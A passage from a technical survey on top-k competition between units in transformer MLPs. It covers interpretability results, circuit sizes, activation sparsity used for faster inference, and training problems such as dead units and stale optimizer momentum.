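For the remaining tests, Korznikov and colleagues chose the model with M = 32 and k = 8, the sparsest one with few dead units. They scored it with AutoInterp on 100 random units. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each unit based on the passages that activated it most. It then used only this description to sort 20 new passages into those that activated the unit and those that did not, with 10 of each. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

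| Model | Units per layer | Active per token | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same error as top-k | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as top-k | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The top-k units are not clearer just because the model is weaker, since a dense model with the same error scores 0.605. Extra width leaves more room for separate features and does appear to help a little, but a dense model with all 8,192 units scores 0.667. The remaining gain of 0.2 comes from the competition and is far larger than the uncertainty.

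This test is also stronger evidence than the two-minute inspections of SoLU units, because the description has to predict new cases. But it has the same weaknesses. The test included few weak activations, because the researchers sampled active passages in proportion to how strongly the unit fired. And if the passages where the unit was silent are ordinary ones, few of them come close to matching the description.

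Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random units by hand, four from each layer, and found a specific meaning for every one. Some respond to a word or a group of words, such as "dizzy" or planning verbs. Others depend on context. One fires on "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and another fires on the lesson that a character learns at the end of a story. They did not inspect dense units in the same way, so these examples illustrate the score but do not provide a further comparison between the two kinds of unit.

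Even with only eight winners per token, a unit with a clear meaning at its peak activation can have a vague one when it fires weakly. The published displays include activations at about a tenth of each unit's peak. Some units keep their meaning at this level. A unit for "good" and "great" still fires on "fun" and "great", and the unit for learning a lesson fires on "learned that". But a unit in the fourth layer that marks the colon or dash before a surprising sight, as in "something they had never seen before", fires on words like "it" and "that" in unrelated sentences.

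### Circuits of about a dozen units

If each unit has one meaning, a short list of units should explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", for which the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. They ranked the MLP units by how much each affected this probability, then built up a set from the top of the ranking, keeping several candidate sets at each step.

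Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" when every unit outside the set is zero, divided by the normal probability. Completeness, which should be low, is the same ratio when only the units in the set are zero. With 11 units, faithfulness was 0.95 and completeness 0.2. Setting 11 random units to zero instead left the probability of "eat" at 99.8% of normal.

The 11 units form an interpretable chain. In the first layer, some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a named character and to signs of hunger. Units in the last three layers raise the probability of verbs, especially "eat". Forcing the hunger unit to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

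They repeated the search for 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 units. Across all 16 prompts, the median number of units needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.95 was 12, though the number varied from prompt to prompt.

| Prompt | Next word | Units needed | Probability left without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 20% |
| "He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner" | table | 19 | 1% |
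| "She brushed her hair and looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 91% |
| "She put on her shoes and ran out the" | door | 49 | 2% |
| "He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny" | paper | more than 50 | – |

Three units are enough to produce "mirror", but they are hardly necessary because other units lead to the same word. An explanation based only on those three would miss most of what supports the prediction. With 20 units removed per prompt, the median probability left was 12%.

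Three features of this experiment make small circuits easier to find. Only 40 of the 40,960 MLP units are active at any token, which rules out most of the network from the start. The circuits exclude attention, which keeps working normally. Every prompt has an ending that the model predicts with a probability of at least 80%. Korznikov and colleagues report no circuit sizes for their dense models, so the experiment does not show how much the competition between units shrinks the circuits. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement in ordinary language models, but those models were larger and the task was different.

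Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the model is too small to represent abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or connections across long texts. Its error of 1.466 corresponds to a perplexity of 4.3, which indicates how predictable the stories are. A unit for "learned a lesson" is easy to describe partly because so many stories end that way.

### Competition only during training

*Self-Ablating Transformers* describes a third arrangement, in which the competition is used only during training. Extra weights calculate a relevance score for each MLP unit and each attention unit, and only the units with the k highest scores stay active, so the winners are not necessarily the units with the largest activations. The local version selects units separately in each layer, while the global version selects them for all layers at once, based on a first pass through the whole network.

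During training, the network processes each text twice, once with every unit on and once with only the winners on, and learns from the sum of the two errors. It therefore learns to predict well from a few units without depending on the gates. Removing the gates after training leaves a standard transformer.

To compute gradients, the method replaces the hard choice with a softmax, which divides each score's distance from the threshold by T, the gap between the lowest-scoring winner and the highest-scoring loser. For example, with k = 2 and the scores (2.1, 0.3, 1.9, −0.5, 2.0, 0.1), the gap is 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1. The three highest scores get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the rest get almost nothing. The unit that scores 1.9 is off but still receives a gradient through its 9% weight. Because T equals the gap, the lowest-scoring winner always has e (about 2.7) times the weight of the highest-scoring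 loser.

The models had 3.6 million parameters, including the gates, and were also trained on TinyStories. The table gives results for the local version. The second column counts the connections in the circuit for a task in which the model must work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The third column gives the average number of active features in an SAE trained on one layer of each model.

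| k | Connections in the circuit | Active SAE features | Perplexity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 79 | 7.22 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 36 | 5.00 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 30 | 4.01 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 54 | 4.90 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 36 | 5.33 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

All the gated models have smaller circuits and need fewer SAE features, but their perplexity is 13% to 15% higher, and up to 22% higher in the global version. There is no steady trend with k. When k falls from 4 to 2, the circuit grows from 30 connections to 54, but in the global version it shrinks from 41 to 30. Because the differences are so irregular, the 62% reduction that the paper highlights is best read as the most favourable of eight results. The circuit search also used the same cut-off for every model, so a model with less confident predictions could keep fewer connections for that reason alone.

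The test of single units gave a smaller gain. For the global model with k = 2, a language model's descriptions predicted the units' activations with an average correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.41 without gates. Korznikov and colleagues found a much larger gain, though with a different test, in a model that keeps the competition after training. Competition used only during training seems to have a weaker effect than competition that still sets activations to zero when the units are examined.

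The paper's most surprising claim is that interpretability improved while overall sparsity fell, which it bases on a rise in the L1 norm in every gated model. The L1 norm adds up absolute values rather than counting active units, so it can rise because more values are nonzero or because the same ones have become larger. The paper also describes it as a norm of activations in one place and of weights in another. A rise in activity would not be very surprising, because nothing holds the losing units at zero once the gates are removed.

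### Up to 1.3 billion parameters

Wide top-k layers take more memory and compute to train as models grow. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) estimated that putting an ordinary top-k dictionary with about 35,000 learned directions in front of every MLP of a 1.3-billion-parameter model would raise the total to 4.5 billion parameters and reduce training speed to a third.

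Their alternative, the ParityTransformer, uses directions that are fixed in advance and take almost no memory. It computes each feature's direction from the binary digits of the feature's number. Each coordinate of the direction has its own subset of the digits, and its sign is plus if that subset contains an even number of ones and minus if it contains an odd number. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and last digits has two ones, so its sign is plus, while a coordinate that uses the last two digits has a single one, so its sign is minus.

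If the selections are chosen well, any two directions are nearly at right angles. In a hidden state of 2,048 coordinates, a feature at strength 1 reads as at most about 0.04 along any other direction, compared with 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. The directions are fixed, so the network has to learn what to store along each one.

Before each MLP, the model first picks the 16 coordinates of the hidden state with the largest absolute values. It then scores only the features linked to those 16 and picks another 32. The MLP receives only a sum of these 48 directions, rescaled to the original length, so its output must depend on the 48 active features. Attention takes the dense hidden state as input directly. In early trials, putting the same step before attention gave a similar prediction error but less interpretable features.

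The larger ParityTransformer and the largest model of Takahashi and colleagues both have 24 layers and a width of 2,048, and both were trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. The ParityTransformer scores 38.5% on HellaSwag and 31.1% on LAMBADA, compared with 27.9% and 35.1% for the other model. The two projects used different training methods, so the placement of the competition may not explain the gap on HellaSwag. The ParityTransformer's HellaSwag score still shows that a model with a top-k step in every layer can do clearly better than chance on this test.

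Mack and colleagues report the extra training compute more openly than the other papers do. The ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same prediction error that a dense model of the same shape reached after 3 billion, and the dense model processed each token 1.2 times as fast. Training the ParityTransformer to a given level therefore takes about eight times as much compute. For a smaller version with 203 million parameters, the factor is about 14. This suggests that the factor falls with model size, but there are only two sizes to compare. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that some competition between activations improves the balance between capability and interpretability in those models too, but that too much makes it worse again.

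One variant of the 1.3-billion-parameter model has an average AutoInterp score of 0.796, which suggests that many of its features are still easy to describe. Mack and colleagues trained this variant with two extra objectives, one of which they added because it improved AutoInterp. The variant scores 26.4% on LAMBADA, below the dense model's 29.3%, so the best scores for capability and interpretability come from different networks.

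Letting strongly negative scores win can also make features harder to interpret. Mack and colleagues selected with AbsTopK and found that a feature's positive and negative activations mostly stood for unrelated concepts rather than opposite ones. They had to count each feature as two to interpret it.

Some much larger models are designed to be interpretable, but they put the constraint elsewhere in the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It has a module of concepts between the main network and the final step that predicts the next token. Across models of different sizes, adding such a module changed the rate at which performance improves with computation by only a small, fixed amount. The hidden layers before the module have no top-k step, and their units can be as polysemantic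 as those of any other model.

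## Top-k layers for cheaper inference

The ParityTransformer needs several times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar quality. But most values in a top-k layer are zero, and a computer can skip multiplications by zero, so other researchers use top-k layers to reduce the compute needed to run language models.

### What a zero saves

Each unit in an MLP has input weights, which produce its score, and output weights, which are multiplied by its value. If the value is zero, the computer does not have to read or multiply the output weights. The input weights are harder to skip, because the computer normally needs them to determine whether the unit wins. Skipping them requires a way to identify the winners in advance that uses less computation than calculating every score.

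The table shows this calculation for an MLP with the dimensions used in Google's *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The hidden state has 2,304 coordinates, and 1,106 of the 13,824 units (8%) are active. Each weight is used in one multiplication per token.

| Method | Input weights used | Output weights used | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | 31.9 million | 31.9 million | 100% |
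| Skip the losers' output weights | 31.9 million | 2.5 million | 54% |
| Choose the winners from 1,024 coordinates, then skip the losers | 15.6 million | 2.5 million | 28% |
| Know the winners in advance at no cost | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 8% |

Skipping only the output weights saves at most half, however few units are active. In the third row, the computer scores every unit with 1,024 coordinates of the hidden state and uses the other 1,280 only for the winners.

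Skipping weight reads matters as much as skipping multiplications. When a model answers one user, it produces one token at a time, and reading the weights from memory then usually takes longer than multiplying by them.

### Sparsity without competition

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, by Li and colleagues at Google, measured how many units were active in the MLPs of T5, a language model with ReLU units. Before training, about half of the units were active for each token, as one would expect from random weights. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, although nothing in the training objective encouraged sparsity. Larger models had a smaller share of active units. In the layer that the paper examined most closely, every unit was active on some tokens, but about 93.5% of the units were active on less than a tenth of them.

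Li and colleagues looked for the cause of this sparsity by training image transformers on random labels, on random images, and on an unlimited supply of both. The activations still became much sparser than at the start, so neither the structure of natural data nor spare capacity fully explains the sparsity. They suggest that it comes from the early steps of gradient descent, when a unit's output weights are random and an active unit therefore adds a random vector to the output. With a squared error, a unit with value a raises the expected error by a²/2 times the average squared length of that vector, so gradient descent tends to lower every positive value. The proof covers only the first step, because after that the output weights depend on the data.

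Li and colleagues then imposed top-k on the same kind of model, which guarantees sparsity for every token from the first step of training. Keeping 64 units per layer in T5, or 256 in an image transformer, was enough to nearly match the ordinary model's accuracy. The gain in speed was small, with an 11-billion-parameter T5 generating text about 10% faster on Google's TPU chips when k was 128 or less.

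Most language models have since dropped ReLU. In a modern gated MLP, each unit computes two scores, passes one through a smooth function such as SiLU, and multiplies the results. This predicts text slightly better but produces almost no exact zeros. Some recent models keep a form of ReLU and get sparsity without competition between units. *BitSparse* (2026) measured 93% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU. In *Sparsing Law* (2024), Luo, Song and colleagues trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model with 93.5% sparsity that ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version.

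*Q-Sparse* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies top-k to activations throughout the model and trains with straight-through gradients, which also reach the activations that top-k sets to zero. The zeros in a matrix's input are known before the multiplication starts, so the computer can skip the matching weights without predicting where the zeros will be. Wang and colleagues report results comparable to dense models, both for models trained from scratch and for existing models they trained further. They needed a separate version, Block Q-Sparse, to process several inputs together.

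### Spark Transformer

Chong You and colleagues retrained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model on the same 2 trillion tokens, but with top-k in every MLP. They had to remove the computation spent on finding the winners and on computing the losers' scores.

Even an approximate top-k routine designed for Google's chips made training more than ten times slower. Spark instead estimates the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the d scores:

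θ = mean(x) + std(x) × Q(1 − k/d),

where Q(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For 8% winners, Q(0.92) is about 1.41. If the scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is about 1.8. Spark subtracts it from every score and sets negative results to zero, which prevents jumps in the same way as in the SDMLP.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, close to k of them will exceed the threshold. This holds at the start of training because the weights are random, and You and colleagues found that it remained approximately true, with the share of active units staying near 8% to the end. Individual tokens can have somewhat more or fewer than k winners.

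Spark splits the hidden state, as in the third row of the table, to avoid scoring every unit in full. It selects the winners using only the first 1,024 coordinates. Each winner's value is its thresholded score from those coordinates, passed through GELU and multiplied by a second score from the other coordinates. The first score defines which units win, so it cannot be wrong about them, although it is usually called a predictor. Earlier methods trained a separate predictor to guess the winners of an existing layer, which added parameters and a training stage.

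The split also improved quality, which You and colleagues had not expected. When they added statistical top-k to Gemma-2's ordinary gated MLPs and attention without splitting the inputs, the training error was clearly higher and the gap kept growing. With the split, the fully trained model scored an average of 0.9% below Gemma-2 on standard benchmarks. This is a much smaller drop than Takahashi and colleagues had with competition in the hidden state, though Spark keeps far more units active and leaves the hidden state dense.

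Having too few winners reduces quality. In short training runs, quality was about the same with 5% to 10% of units active but worse with 3%. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) found the same range in two other small networks, an image classifier and a language model. Replacing ReLU with top-k at 10% made no measurable difference over 15 paired runs, while 3% was worse in every pair. In the image classifier, this drop shrank from 3.5 points to 1.8 when the layer was made four times as wide.

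Spark also limits attention to 256 earlier tokens, and the two changes together cut the arithmetic per token by a factor of 2.5. The measured speedups are smaller. On a four-core processor, Spark took 86 milliseconds to generate a token and Gemma-2 took 141, so Spark was 1.64 times as fast. Skipping the zeros made Spark up to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core processor and up to 1.40 times as fast on an NVIDIA T4, a low-end graphics processor (GPU).

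Gemma 3n, a released model, already uses a version of this method. The Gemma documentation's *Gemma3n E4B* page gives a sparsity of 95% for the first ten of the model's 35 layers and zero for the rest. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* page lists activation sparsity as a new feature, and a later version of the page identifies it as statistical top-k. Gemma 3n is meant for phones and laptops, which usually serve one user at a time. According to Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, the same architecture powers the next generation of Gemini Nano, the company's model for phones.

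### Thresholds for finished models

Retraining a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several methods zero some of the activations in an already trained model. *CATS* (2024) runs a gated MLP on 500 samples of training data and records the absolute values of its activations. It sets the cutoff at the 70th percentile to get 70% zeros, about 0.15 in one example, then zeroes any activation with a smaller absolute value. TEAL, from *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024), applies cutoffs to the inputs of both the attention and MLP matrices.

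These methods compare each unit with a constant, so units don't compete and the number of active units varies. The constant has to differ between layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept a fixed number of neurons per layer in Qwen 3, the smallest value kept was about ten times as large in late layers as in early ones.

A model trained without forced zeros learns to use all its small values, so it tolerates fewer zeros than a model trained with them. In the comparison by You and colleagues, CATS at 50% zeros saved a third of the MLP's arithmetic and lost 1.5% to 2.4% in quality. Spark saved 72% and lost 0.9%, but the figures come from different models and benchmarks.

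*Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, makes a more direct comparison. Model casting takes a partly trained model, replaces SiLU with a function that is zero for negative scores, and continues training with a penalty on the size of the activations. The penalty grows or shrinks until the chosen share of values is zero. At equal prediction error, casting reduced the MLP's arithmetic by a factor of 2.0, compared with 1.4 for TEAL and for another thresholding method. All the models had the same amount of training.

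In a gated MLP, the computer must multiply by one of the three weight matrices in full to find which activations are zero, so skipping the zeros can reduce the arithmetic by at most a factor of 3. With 90% zeros, the factor is 3/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5. Lomeli and colleagues raise this limit by building the first matrix from two much smaller ones plus a fixed matrix with a single nonzero entry per row. Like Spark, this design reduces the computation needed to choose the active units. At 90% sparsity, it reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 5.8 and raises the prediction error by 0.93%.

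*NeuroPrefetcher* (2026) predicts which units of a trained model will be active so that it can load their weights from storage before they are needed. Predicting whether each unit in every layer will be active would need a large predictor that is hard to train. The method therefore groups the patterns of active units into clusters and predicts only which cluster comes next.

### Why GPUs gain less

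A GPU is fastest when it multiplies large, regular blocks of numbers. With top-k, the winners are scattered across the layer and differ for each token, so the GPU has to gather separate rows of weights and keep a list of where they are. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues note in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) that official software for sparse multiplication is often slower than the dense version, despite doing far less arithmetic. Hunter and colleagues avoided this problem with custom circuits, but language models mostly run on general-purpose chips.

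Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, wrote GPU software for this purpose that uses a new sparse format. A GPU computes a layer's scores in tiles, each on a different part of the chip. Standard sparse formats collect the nonzero values of a whole row, so the parts of the chip must wait for one another or a second program must read all the scores again. The new format packs each tile's nonzero values as soon as the tile is finished.

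This works well for ReLU because whether a score is kept depends only on whether it is positive. An exact top-k threshold depends on every score in the layer, so no tile can discard anything until every tile has been computed. With statistical top-k, the tiles need to share only a mean and a standard deviation. Competition within small groups would need no sharing between tiles if each group fitted inside one tile.

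Cetin and colleagues therefore produced their zeros with ReLU and a mild penalty on the size of the activations. In their 2-billion-parameter model, an average of 24 units per layer were active, which is far sparser than the 3% at which top-k began to lose quality. Mean accuracy on seven tasks was 48.8%, compared with 49.1% for the dense model. The penalty may work at greater sparsity partly because it lets the number of active units vary between tokens, while a fixed k gives every token the same number. Within a layer, some tokens activated more than ten times as many units as the average. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" activated few, while words such as "formaldehyde" activated many.

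The table shows measured speeds, which indicate the size of the gains. They can't be used to rank the methods because the tests used different models, hardware and baselines.

| Method | Active units | Speed-up | What the test timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark, top-k | 8% | up to 1.79× | Whole model, 16-core processor, one sequence |
| Spark, top-k | 8% | up to 1.40× | Whole model, T4 GPU, one sequence |
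| Model casting | about 10% | 1.53× | Whole model, ordinary processor, one sequence |
| Model casting | about 10% | 2.06× | MLPs only, GPU, one sequence |
| Casting with the cheaper first matrix | about 10% | 3.31× | MLPs only, GPU, one sequence |
| ReLU with a penalty | 24 units on average | 1.21× | Whole model, H100 GPUs, large batches |

The saving is harder to obtain when the GPU processes several users' texts together, because it must read a unit's weights if any token in the batch needs them. If 90% of units were zero for each token, independently of the other tokens, only 43% of units (0.9^8) would be inactive for all eight tokens in a batch. Lomeli and colleagues measured 59% for eight unrelated prompts and 74% for eight consecutive tokens of one text, so real tokens share more active units than chance would predict. Spark's throughput hardly changed when You and colleagues went from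 processing one token at a time to two, because the two tokens had few active units in common. The advantage returned with large batches, where arithmetic takes longer than reading weights and the processor can still skip each token's own zeros.

### Units without an activation function

Mixture-of-experts models solve the memory problem by switching large blocks of units on and off together. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, takes the opposite approach and makes each expert a single unit. The design, called sgatlin, replaces the MLP with a large pool of linear units and a small gating network that picks k = 8 of them. If z is the hidden state, the output is

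Σ g_i (w_in,i · z) w_out,i,

summed over the eight winners. Here w_in,i and w_out,i are the input and output weights of unit i, and g_i is its score from the gating network. The full layer adds up several such sums, each with its own pool.

The gating network computes two short lists of scores. Each unit is assigned its own pair, one score from each list, and its total is their sum, so two lists of 1,000 scores are enough for a million units. The eight best pairs can only combine the eight highest scores from each list, so the network has to compare just 64 sums. The computation needed to choose units therefore grows with the square root of the number of units. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters.

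Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on four compute budgets and compared sgatlin with two dense MLPs and two mixture-of-experts designs. At equal compute, sgatlin's perplexity was competitive at every budget. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of a 1.2-billion-parameter model at the largest budget.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Gating network from an earlier design, PEER | 18.30 |
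| Swish (another name for SiLU) added to the units | 20.64 |
| GELU added | 20.84 |
| ReLU added | 21.09 |

The activation function that normally gives a network its power would do harm here. With ReLU, every winner whose w_in,i · z is negative would output zero, so fewer than eight units would contribute. Without it, a unit can push the prediction in either direction. Schug concludes that the choice of winners provides enough nonlinearity. However, the gating score g_i is a second source of nonlinearity because it also depends on z, so the layer is linear only if the scores stay fixed. As long as the same units win, doubling z would quadruple the output.

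The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and Schug cautions that these do not translate directly into training time on current hardware. The computer must also store the whole pool, even though each token uses very little of it.

In a small interpretability study, Schug trained a four-layer sgatlin model on TinyStories and treated each token's list of gating scores as a description of the circuit that processed it. Similar tokens had similar lists. Names formed a cluster near the pronouns, and forms of "to be" formed another. For the word "dog" in a new sentence, the ten closest matches in other stories included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". For "wore", the closest matches were distant and seemed unrelated.

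Schug also tested whether these circuits carry facts. The model had learned pairs such as "The turtle was slow". While it processed one noun, Schug replaced its gating scores with those for another noun and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. Replacing the scores had a moderate effect, which was larger at the noun than at the last word before the prediction, and much larger in all four layers together than in any single layer.

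The study examines sets of winners, so its results are compatible with a combinatorial code. Units that contribute in both directions may be especially hard to label, as Mack and colleagues found with features that could be positive or negative.

Efficiency researchers seldom ask whether individual units are monosemantic. You and colleagues mention in passing that active neurons may correspond to concepts, but they test Spark for quality, sparsity and speed. Cetin and colleagues examine which words activate many units, but not what the units represent. Spark's units may not resemble the clear ones in small top-k models. Spark keeps about 1,100 units active per layer, while the main model of Korznikov and colleagues keeps eight, so Spark's units are probably under less pressure to specialise.

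## Dead units and unstable training

A layer that keeps only eight units per token pushes each unit to specialise, but it is harder to train. Most units learn nothing from any given token, and some stop learning altogether.

### How a losing unit stays a loser

Suppose two units compete for one place on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the first input is much more common. Unit A has the weights (1.0, 0.5) and unit B has (0.9, 0.7), so A wins the first input by 1.0 to 0.9 and B wins the second by 1.1 to 1.0. Training on the first input raises A's first weight to 1.2 because A's output reduces the error there. B's weights stay the same, since a losing unit gets no gradient. But the change also raises A's score on the second input to 1.12, so A now wins both inputs and keeps improving on them, while B gets no gradient from either.

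In a large layer, the k-th highest score rises as the winning units improve, and units below it fall further behind. Their outgoing weights aren't updated either, so a unit that wins by chance adds an untrained vector to the output. This usually increases the error, and the gradient then lowers the unit's score. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, worsens the problem because a dead unit has no gradient to offset the shrinkage. A dead unit can recover if the winning units' scores fall or if earlier layers change its inputs.

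Units that lose don't learn, so they tend to keep losing. This loop is weaker when each unit competes with only a few others. In the maxout networks with groups of five, almost every unit won on some inputs. Leaky learning breaks the loop by also updating the units that lose, and boosting breaks it by making frequent winners less likely to win.

Gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021, is a different problem that does not require competition between units. When a network classifies an example correctly with 99% probability, the gradient from that example is only about a fiftieth of what it was at 50%. If one easily learned feature is enough to reach 99%, further training does little to teach the network other features that would also predict the class. The gradient is small in this case because the error is small, whereas a losing unit in a top-k layer gets no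 gradient even when the error is large.

The two problems can occur together. Barez and colleagues list a similar cause of dead units in sparse autoencoders: once some units cover the common patterns, it is hard for the others to contribute anything useful. Such a unit might stay inactive even if it received a gradient.

### Stale momentum

The optimizer can also kill units. Adam, which most language models use in some form, keeps two running averages for each weight: m for the gradient g and v for its square. With common settings, each step computes

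m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

then changes the weight by −η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. (This leaves out two small corrections.) If g is the same at every step, the weight moves by η each time.

When the unit stops winning, g becomes zero, but m shrinks by only a tenth per step. The weight therefore keeps moving in its old direction, by about 9η in total. This drift does not depend on the current inputs and may push the unit further below the threshold.

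The opposite problem appears if the unit wins again after a long silence. After 10,000 silent steps, v has almost vanished. A new gradient g of the usual size then gives m = 0.1g and √v ≈ 0.032g, so the weight moves by about 3η. If the unit falls silent again, the leftover momentum brings the total change from that single gradient to about 31η, which can easily ruin the unit.

Bricken and colleagues, who named this problem "stale momentum", found that Adam and a related optimizer, RMSProp, left a large share of their units dead, so they switched to gradient descent without momentum. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) instead used SparseAdam, which skips weights that have no gradient, and reports far fewer dead units in large SAEs. Averaging v over fewer steps should also help. Takahashi and colleagues set its decay rate to 0.95 instead of 0.999. With that setting,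 the same late win would move a weight by about 6η instead of 31η.

### When winners swap during training

If an update changes the winners for some inputs, the output jumps for those inputs, and the error may rise even though the gradient implied it would fall. Averaging over many inputs reduces this effect. Korznikov and colleagues used 16,384 tokens per step, and Gao and colleagues used 131,072 for most of their SAEs.

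No one seems to have directly measured how much the jumps disrupt training, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs for GPT-4 became unstable at higher learning rates unless they clipped the gradients (scaled down any that were too large). They also call clipping essential in their work on weight-sparse transformers. But clipping is standard for ordinary language models too, and the SAEs for the much smaller GPT-2 were trained without it. In the weight-sparse models, most weights are also set to zero after every training step, which is a separate source of sudden changes.

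The exact choice of winners may matter little. The weight-sparse models did not seem especially sensitive to approximate top-k selection, provided that the last few training steps used the exact rule. Approximate methods mostly make mistakes near the threshold, where winners and losers also swap places. One approximate method did harm training, but the researchers attributed this to how it divided up the matrix.

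Subtracting the threshold from the winners' scores removes the jumps. This made the SDMLP much more accurate, but the experiment measured forgetting, so it does not show that jumps make a single task harder to learn.

### Wider and sparser layers lose more units

The table compares the shares of dead units in several networks. All the models of Korznikov and colleagues used resampling, a remedy described below.

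| Network | Units in the layer | Winners | Remedy | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k language model | 8,192 | 8 | Resampling | 3.5% |
| Top-k language model | 16,384 | 16 | Resampling | 15.7% |
| Top-k language model | 16,384 | 8 | Resampling | 22.9% |
| SAE for GPT-2 small | 2 million | 32 | None | up to 90% |
| SAE for GPT-4 | 16 million | – | Auxiliary loss, tied initialization | 7% |

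With eight winners, doubling the width of the language model's layers raised the share of dead units more than sixfold. The wider model still had more live units, about 12,600 per layer compared with 7,900, but over 40% of the added capacity was wasted. Allowing 16 winners only partly reduced this waste.

These units die even though there are enough wins to keep every unit alive. If all 16,384 units won equally often, each would be active on about one token in 2,000, nearly 500 times the rate below which Korznikov and colleagues count a unit as dead. The wins are unevenly distributed, as the feedback loop would predict.

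Units in wider layers also get less training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE for GPT-2 needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of units. With k fixed, an SAE ten times as wide therefore trains on about four times as many tokens, but its average unit is active on only 40% as many tokens over the whole run. They note that this trend must eventually break, because each unit's training signal would otherwise approach zero.

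The share of units counted as dead depends on the definition. Korznikov and colleagues count a unit as dead if it is active on fewer than one in a million validation tokens, while Gao and colleagues do so if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues give one in 10,000 as an example of a cut-off, but say it should depend on the setting. A unit active on one token in 100,000 would be dead by the one-in-10,000 cut-off and alive by the other two definitions.

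### Replacing or retraining dead units

Resampling gives a dead unit new weights. Korznikov and colleagues check every 1,000 steps and randomly reinitialise any unit that is active on fewer than five tokens in a million. That threshold is about 80 wins per 1,000 steps, compared with 16,000 for the average unit in their main model. A reinitialised unit must still compete with units that have trained for much longer, so it may die again. The researchers trained no comparison model without resampling, so its benefit is unknown.

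Anthropic used a more targeted version in SAEs. It sets a dead unit's incoming weights to match an input that the SAE reconstructs poorly, so the unit should win where there is still an error to reduce.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues trains dead units without replacing them. The SAE first reconstructs an activation vector x as x̂ in the usual way, leaving an error e = x − x̂. The units that have been silent for 10 million tokens then hold a separate competition. The highest-scoring of them, typically 512, produce a vector ê that tries to reconstruct the error. The total loss is

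‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) × ‖e − ê‖².

The second term gives dead units a gradient and trains them on what the live units miss. It adds only about 10% to the computation, because the SAE has already calculated all the scores.

Gao and colleagues combined this with tied initialization, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights initially point in the same direction. Suppose a unit has the direction d, of length 1. Its score is d·x and it outputs (d·x)d, so if it is the only winner, it reduces the squared error by (d·x)². If its outgoing weights instead pointed in a random direction, an output of size s would on average increase the squared error by s². A tied unit is therefore useful from its first win, and the gradient is less likely to push it out of the competition.

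The 90% and 7% figures come from SAEs of different sizes trained on different models, so they are not a direct before-and-after comparison. Gao and colleagues also tested the two methods on the GPT-2 SAE with 2 million units. With either method or both, the number of dead units rose early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues report that the auxiliary loss removed almost all dead units by the end of training.

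These methods are harder to use in a hidden layer. An SAE is trained to reconstruct a known activation, so its remaining error is easy to calculate. An MLP inside a language model has no such target, and its output need not resemble its input. A similar auxiliary loss would need another way to estimate the error left by the live units.

"Ghost grads", a forerunner of the auxiliary loss, greatly improved SAEs for one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger models, according to an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers did not fully understand why the method worked, and a bug in their code turned out to have improved the results.

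Preventing dead units may work better than reviving them. *Aligned Training* (2026) restricts how an SAE's weights can change so that its units keep activating. It reports almost no dead units, including in top-k SAEs, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 units. Gao and colleagues also noticed that lowering the learning rate during training could reduce the number of dead units, but they did not test this systematically.

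### Starting dense

Another way to prevent dead units is to introduce the competition gradually. Bricken and colleagues based the SDMLP's gradual reduction of k on young brains, in which some cells excite their neighbours at first and later inhibit them.

Takahashi and colleagues keep k fixed and fade out the losers. Their activation is

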